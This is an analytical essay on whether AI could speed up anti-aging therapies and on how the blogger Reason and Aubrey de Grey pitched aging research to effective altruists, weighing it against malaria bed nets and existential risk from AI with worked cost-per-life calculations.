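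The same review gives some reason to doubt that lack of money was the only obstacle. In 2010 Reason cited regenerative medicine as a field with real support, yet in 2025 he described engineers as making slow progress on thin patches of heart tissue. The prospect of organs made to order by the 2030s now looks optimistic. Research on aging has also received large sums since 2013, but the field has not jumped ahead by twenty years. Reason describes Altos Labs, which works on reprogramming, as having "immense funding", and Fortune (2025) reported that Retro Biosciences, backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, was trying to raise $1 billion. Reason could fairly answer that much of this money went to reprogramming instead of the wider SENS programme, and that it has had only a few years to produce results.

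He had already qualified the claim. In Fight Aging!'s *Progress Towards Rejuvenation as a Matter of Investment*, apparently written in 2023, he argued that many steps in developing a therapy take at least a few years no matter how much anyone spends. He wrote that under present regulation, most successful therapies will need more than a decade to get from the laboratory to widespread use, even if several well-funded teams compete. This is closer to his 2005 argument about the "old human timetable" than to his reply to Goertzel, and it does not depend on when strong AI arrives.

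### Whether AI can shorten the trials

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made the boldest recent version of Goertzel's argument. In a 2024 essay he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He has a commercial interest in people believing this, but he does address de Grey's objection, which was about a system that only analysed existing knowledge. Amodei's AI would design experiments and run them, either by controlling laboratory robots or by instructing people as a senior scientist instructs graduate students.

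David Wood quotes the essay in *Solving aging* (2024) and disagrees with the idea that AI is all anyone needs. Wood is executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, where de Grey now works, so he has an interest as well. He points out that AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of measured protein structures that scientists had been building since 1971. Nobody has a comparable collection for treatments that repair the damage of aging. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGo Zero, played Go against itself for three days with no human examples, then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But it was given the rules of Go, while biologists have to discover a cell's rules by observation. Wood also worries that AI progress could stall, that governments could halt it, or that AI could kill people instead of curing them. He wants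 to fund work on aging now and thinks AI startups are drawing money away from it.

Insilico's own drug, rentosertib, shows how much time AI has saved so far. AI helped the company find the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019 and design a molecule against it. The last stage of testing, for a lung-scarring disease, began only this year, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). In September, Insilico and its academic partners reported that patients on the drug in an earlier trial also looked up to six years younger on six "aging clocks", algorithms that estimated their biological age from proteins. eWeek's *An AI-Generated Drug Was Built for Lung Disease* cautions that healthier lungs could explain part of this. Zhavoronkov expects to need another decade to prove that rentosertib works against aging,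 if regulators approve it at all.

Yet Zhavoronkov said in 2024 that the field needed "a ChatGPT moment", as Hetzner reported in *Only an AI breakthrough can help humans live longer, argues drug developer* (2024). He agrees with Goertzel about discovering drugs and with Reason about testing them, and the two positions are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that a therapy takes 12 years, with 4 spent on discovery and 8 on trials. An AI that made discovery instantaneous would save a third of the time, and could save more only by changing the trials.

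One way to change them is to put better drugs into trials. If a full set of trials costs $100 million and one drug in ten succeeds, each success costs $1 billion on average. If one in five succeeds, the cost falls to $500 million. AI would then ease the shortage of money that Reason complains about, although each successful drug would spend just as long in testing. Drug companies already pay for the chance of better drugs from AI. MedCity News (2026) reported that Eli Lilly had paid Insilico $115 million for rights to new drugs, with up to $2.63 billion more to follow if they do well.

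Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* separates the success rate of trials from their speed in the same way, and gives reasons for doubt about both. Researchers have good animal models of osteoporosis, but the cost of trials still deters investors, especially in chronic diseases that need large numbers of patients, and aging is about as chronic as a condition can be. AI also needs rich data from people, particularly from small early trials, before it can design much better drugs, so faster trials may have to come first. FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, an interview with the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, is a more optimistic account of how AI can help researchers interpret complex datasets, form hypotheses and design experiments. That could lead to better drugs, but it would not by itself make trials shorter.

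Reason appears not to have discussed general AI on Fight Aging! between 2023 and 2026, so it is unclear whether language models have changed his mind. His list of companies he would like people to start, Fight Aging!'s *Request for Startups in the Rejuvenation Biotechnology Space, 2025 Edition* (2025), includes no AI company. He does ask there for cheaper and faster trials, and notes that Australia runs early ones at about half the American cost. He blames regulators for most of the expense and calls most of their requirements unnecessary. The plasma exchange results are a reason for caution here, because only tests in people could show that the benefits promised by animal studies did not carry over. Reason also wants overseas stem cell clinics to publish their results, which now go "into the void". That would give an AI some of the human data it lacks, although he does not mention this use.

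His review of 2025 mentions machine learning only as the method behind aging clocks, but these clocks may be AI's best chance of shortening trials. If a clock reliably predicted how long people would live, researchers could test a treatment in a year or two instead of waiting for patients to die. Reason wrote that even the established clocks need far more calibration against treatments with a known effect on mortality. Researchers can do some of this calibration with stored blood from old studies, but for a new kind of drug they would still have to follow patients for years to learn whether a younger reading meant a longer life.

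## The appeal to effective altruists

Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide where money and work will do the most good. By 2018 they had settled on three main fields, which *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* lists as global poverty and the diseases that go with it, animal suffering, and global risks, especially from AI. Aging was not on the list, but between 2018 and 2020 Reason argued that it belonged at the top.

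### How effective altruists rank causes

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglect and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, neglect is how little money and work already go into it, and tractability is how much further people would get by adding more. One common version turns these into fractions that multiply together:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more money) × (% more money per extra dollar)

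The last fraction measures neglect. A million dollars is a 10 percent increase for a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1 percent for a field that spends $1 billion. Funding work on a large problem can still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to make progress on it, or if many others already fund it.

AI risk does well on scale, since extinction would kill everyone and prevent all later generations, and for years only a handful of people worked on it. It was much less clear whether they could achieve anything. In 2010 Holden Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell, called the risks and benefits of AI enormous but did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. It bothered him that the arguments for such charities seemed equally strong regardless of the facts about the world, the plan or the staff. He also worried about "Pascal's mugging", in which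 a stranger promises such a vast reward that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Karnofsky could not estimate the Institute's chance of success, and he did not want the size of the possible benefit to settle the matter by itself.

Nick Beckstead, later a programme officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied in the comments that voters also act on very small chances. He thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly lower existential risk by one in a billion. With 7 billion people alive, that would save seven lives in expectation. He offered the figure as a minimum, to show that the odds were not absurd. By recent estimates, malaria bed nets avert a death for about $5,500, so a donor could save seven people for under $40,000. On Beckstead's minimum, existential risk comes first only if people not yet born also count.

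Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that he still held his original view. He later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of work on AI risk and is now called Coefficient Giving.

### Reason's posts, 2018 to 2020

Reason first made his case to effective altruists in May 2018, in Fight Aging!'s *Support for Longevity Science is the Most Effective Form of Philanthropy*. He argued that aging causes by far the most suffering and death, that researchers know enough to make progress against it, and that people should end suffering and death as soon as they can. He reckoned, without giving a calculation, that a donor who backed every project claiming to do something about aging would waste three quarters of the money and still do more good than with any other choice. In the comments, one reader listed scale, neglect and solvability and concluded that the best place to give was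 a charity for preserving organs.

The post quoted an estimate of what it would cost to save a life by testing metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, as a treatment for aging. It revised an earlier estimate in *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*, whose lead author is Alexey Turchin. In Turchin's model, radical life extension arrives in 2100 and metformin gives people three more years on average. An extra 250 million people live long enough to benefit, so a $60 million trial saves them for 24 cents each. The reviser thought Turchin had left out two things that roughly cancelled out: discounts for what might go wrong, and the chance that the trial would lead American regulators to accept aging as a condition that drugs can treat.

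Reason thought metformin had little technical merit and was worse than exercise. If it looked good on paper, Reason thought, this reflected the urgency of treating aging more than the quality of the drug. Another possible explanation is that the model gives almost anything an excellent score, in which case it can't help a donor choose.

In *Effective Altruism and Effective Research for Human Longevity* (Fight Aging!, January 2019), Reason praised effective altruists for challenging charities that waste money or come to depend on the problems they are meant to solve. He accepted that philanthropists had reasonably preferred to help the young while medicine could give the old only a few more years. But he believed that rejuvenation therapies would soon give them decades, and that donors should now change their minds, provided they funded the repair of damage rather than drugs that compensate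 for it.

In *An Interview with Reason at Undoing Aging 2019* (2019), given in Berlin that spring, Reason called aging "far worse than anything else that happens anywhere" and said that people in the poorest countries suffer more from it than from war or famine. He thought that most effective altruists were outsiders who did not understand how far rejuvenation was possible, and that they should logically come to support the cause.

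Reason made the last of these appeals in February 2020, in his two-paragraph introduction to Fight Aging!'s *Video and Transcript of Aubrey de Grey Presenting*. He wrote that anyone who runs the numbers will find it hard to avoid concluding that aging is the worst problem affecting humanity. Since the public was far from agreeing, and effective altruists were already working to persuade people to give differently, he hoped they would become "vocal advocates". As with the Singularity Institute in 2006, he was interested in them partly as skilled campaigners.

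Reason does not mention AI risk in either the 2019 or the 2020 post, and in the interview he discusses AI only as a laboratory tool. He compares aging with malaria, poverty, war, famine and ordinary charity, so he never tells effective altruists why aging should come before AI risk, which many of them put first. He appears not to have written about the movement on the blog again after February 2020, though Fight Aging!'s standing appeal, *Fund Research*, still calls rejuvenation research "by far the most cost-effective approach" to reducing human suffering.

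### The comparison with malaria

Reason wrote in 2019 that aging is "something like 600 times worse than malaria", counting only deaths. The World Health Organization estimates in *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024. Aging kills about 36.5 million people a year, 60 times as many. For his figure to be right, aging would have to kill 366 million people a year, roughly six times the number of deaths from all causes. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, but he did not show his calculation. He repeated the ratio in Berlin as a comparison of total "cost to humanity", which is harder to check.

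The ratio is as high as 60 partly because of the money already spent on fighting malaria. According to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), newer bed nets, vaccines and other tools helped prevent a million deaths in 2024. If those people had died too, the ratio would have been about 23.

Malaria also kills mostly young children. If a child who dies of it loses 60 years and an old person who dies of aging loses 10, aging accounts for only about 10 times as many lost years of life as malaria. But if medicine could have given the old person another 1,000 years, the ratio is 1,000. Reason wrote that it hardly matters whether aging is 100 or 1,000 times worse, since either would be a call to action. That is a fair reason to pay attention to aging, but a donor can't choose a cause on that basis alone, because the size of a problem is only the first of the three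 fractions.

In the interview he went further and argued that if people are willing to spend billions on malaria, they should spend trillions on aging. This assumes that a dollar removes the same share of each problem. Bed nets are a good buy because they are cheap and work, and a net in a badly affected village would be just as good a buy if half of the other countries with malaria had eliminated it.

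### A thousand years or a few

In the 2019 post Reason quoted at length from two assessments of aging research, Ascani's *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1* (2019) and Open Philanthropy's *Mechanisms of Aging*. He noted that they differ over how much life the research could add.

Emanuele Ascani judges aging research mainly by how much sooner it would bring longevity escape velocity. Saving a life ordinarily averts 30 to 80 DALYs (years of healthy life lost), because the person had about that long left to live. Ascani thinks someone who reaches escape velocity gains about 1,000 QALYs (years in full health). People in their twenties have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year. If treatment kept everyone's risk at that level, people would live another 1,000 years on average (1 ÷ 0.001), though half would die within about 690 years. Bringing escape velocity forward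 by one year would then save 36.5 million people, each gaining about 1,000 QALYs.

The result depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk of death. For a 10-year-old American girl, that risk is 0.000084, which by the same method would give an expected lifespan of almost 12,000 years, although Turchin's paper gives 5,925. The risk could also be higher than Ascani assumed, because young adults die mainly of accidents, violence and disease, and his figure does not include the chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody. An added 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such a catastrophe, for as long as these people live, would reduce their expected lifespan to 500 years. Anyone who relies on the 1,000 QALYs therefore has a strong reason to want existential risk reduced.

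Open Philanthropy had two biochemists with no background in aging survey the field for about six weeks. They picked out four goals: restoring youthful patterns of gene activity, clearing senescent cells, reviving exhausted stem cells, and growing replacement tissues and organs. Some staff expected that achieving one or two of these would add several years of healthy life, and others expected more. All of them thought average lifespan would stay within the range people already reach naturally. They also had some worries about indefinite lifespans, mainly that power and culture would become entrenched.

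Beckstead turned this into a forecast that by 2067 doctors will not generally agree that any set of treatments has been shown to add 25 years to the average life of healthy adults. He put the probability at 93 percent or more, but the prediction would not count if something like transformative AI caused a historically exceptional speed-up in science. Reason's quotation includes neither the probability nor the exception.

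The staff held this view before they began and wrote that the investigation did not strongly affect it, so their six weeks of work add little evidence against radical life extension. The forecast's wording is also demanding, because doctors need many years to show that a treatment adds 25 years of life. Therapies that arrive in 2060 could work, and Beckstead's forecast could still be correct. On Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020), 104 forecasters put the chance of a 25-year gain at 58 percent, compared with his 7 percent or less. Some of them may be counting on AI, which Beckstead set aside.

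A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose $1 billion of research brings a therapy forward by either a month or a day, and everyone who would have died of aging in that time gains either 1,000 years or 5.

| How much sooner the therapy arrives | Cost per year of life if each person gains 1,000 years | Cost per year of life if each person gains 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| One month (3 million people) | $0.33 | $67 |
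| One day (100,000 people) | $10 | $2,000 |

Bed nets cost about $92 per year of life, if each death averted gives a child 60 years. With a gain of 1,000 years, aging research costs far less per year of life than nets in both rows. With a gain of 5, it costs slightly less than nets in the first row and more than 20 times as much in the second. Reason was right that the expected gain in lifespan makes a large difference to the result.

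Bringing escape velocity forward by a year saves about as many people whether it arrives in 2050 or 2100, so Ascani and Beckstead could both be right. But the later it arrives, the less plausible it is that a donation today changes the date. If AI determines the date, money spent on biology now might not change it at all.

Even a 1 percent chance of 1,000 years is worth 10 years on average, twice the modest gain in the table. Someone who accepts this reasoning about small probabilities for aging will find it hard to reject for existential risk, where the possible gain is far larger, and anyone who shares Karnofsky's suspicion of it will distrust both arguments. Reason's ranking suits donors who will bet on a speculative therapy for people now alive but give little weight to people who might live later, and there may not be many such donors in the movement.

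### What a donation could add

De Grey had spoken to effective altruists before. In *Rejuvenation Technology*, the talk that Reason posted, he said many of them thought researchers understood aging too poorly for money to be well spent. He answered that his seven types of damage had become orthodox biology and that each had a matching type of repair. Asked how much it would take to defeat aging, he said half a billion dollars over ten years would be enough for the early stages, and probably only half that by now, because investors pay once a treatment reaches trials. At $5,500 per death prevented, half a billion dollars of bed nets would save about 91,000 people, and de Grey's programme would match that if it brought the defeat of aging forward by one day.

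This is a low threshold, but someone still has to show that the money would meet it. The same problem came up in a 2026 forum discussion, *Should effective altruists fund aging research*, about a paper that compared donations to aging research with bed nets. The paper supposed that $5,500 could hasten the cure by one second, in which time aging kills about one person. A reader objected that the paper had assumed the impact per dollar, which was the important question.

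Open Philanthropy's staff imagined a funder 30 years earlier who wanted to treat the causes of aging. They thought this funder should have spent much of the money on gene sequencing, microscopes and basic cell biology, because nobody could yet have asked many of the questions that matter now. They suspected the same was still true. Reason and de Grey reject this view because they believe repairing damage takes much less knowledge than understanding how the body produces it.

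Their best example in 2019 was senolytics, drugs that kill senescent cells. Reason expected that a pill that cured arthritis would change the public's mind about aging. De Grey told his audience that Unity Biotechnology had just announced a really good result from a first trial, though one of Reason's readers called it unimpressive. In August 2020 Unity reported that the drug had relieved knee pain no better than a placebo in a larger trial. This suggests that the doubters de Grey had met were not simply behind on the science, though one failed drug doesn't refute the idea of repair.

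Reason's own account also makes aging look less neglected. He said in Berlin that venture capitalists were putting in more than any philanthropic programme could raise, and that he had invested in startups rather than donate to de Grey's foundation because companies can raise money faster. De Grey, whose foundation was spending about $5 million a year, answered that investors pick the easy projects, but a patient needs all the types of damage repaired, so donors should pay for the hard ones. This is a much better argument for giving than the size of the problem, and all three of Reason's posts would have been stronger if he had made it.

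### Aging beside existential risk

Even people who want effective altruists to fund aging research have tended to rank it second or third, after existential risk. The speaker in *Anti-Aging and EA (Recorded Talk)* conceded that work on AI safety, nuclear war and pandemics might be by far the most effective cause, because trillions of people could live in the future. He did not expect to persuade anyone who wanted all the money to go to that work, and he defended aging research as one of the causes that help people soon.

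Reason's claim about the worst problem is open to doubt even without counting those future people. He ranked harms that are already happening, which leaves out extinction however likely it becomes. Aging kills about 0.46 percent of the world's 8 billion people each year, so a yearly extinction risk of 0.46 percent would mean as many expected deaths. An estimate of a 5 percent risk of extinction from AI over the next ten years is slightly above that, at about 0.5 percent a year. Aging would still cause more of the drawn-out suffering that both Reason and de Grey thought worse than death itself.

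Turchin and his co-authors avoid choosing between the two causes by calling them complementary, and they write that nobody should fight aging in place of existential risk. Part of their reasoning is that research on aging might benefit the people who pay for it, so it can attract partly selfish money that would never have gone to AI safety or bed nets. That argument applies to a millionaire who is afraid of growing old. An effective altruist with $1,000 and no such motive still has to choose a cause, and if selfish donors can be relied on to pay for aging research, that is a reason to give the money to something else.

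In *Removing the pressure to rush*, David Wood (2026) gives such a donor a reason to fund aging research for the sake of AI safety. He often hears people argue that superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but that aging certainly will unless AI cures it. People who see no other hope will put up with a reckless race to build such an AI. He thinks they would be less willing to take the risk if researchers showed that ordinary biotechnology can reverse aging. He wants money for an experiment that gives eight repair treatments to middle-aged mice, which normally have about 12 months left, in the hope of at least doubling that. An earlier experiment with four treatments produced additive gains but fell short of the goal.

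Wood runs the foundation that is doing the experiments, and he ends his appeal by asking for donations. The psychology is plausible, and Reason had suggested in 2006 that people with longer lives ahead of them would take more care of the future. But Wood's evidence is conversations he has had, and he grants that profit, geopolitics and prestige also drive the AI race. The same argument would justify paying for clean energy, or anything else that people hope AI will give them. He does not estimate how much the risk would fall, and he presents the mouse work as an addition to AI safety research and regulation. The results may also come too late. Wood thinks success is more likely to come from a follow-up experiment, finished by the end of 2030, and some of the people he hopes to slow down expect to have built their AI by then.
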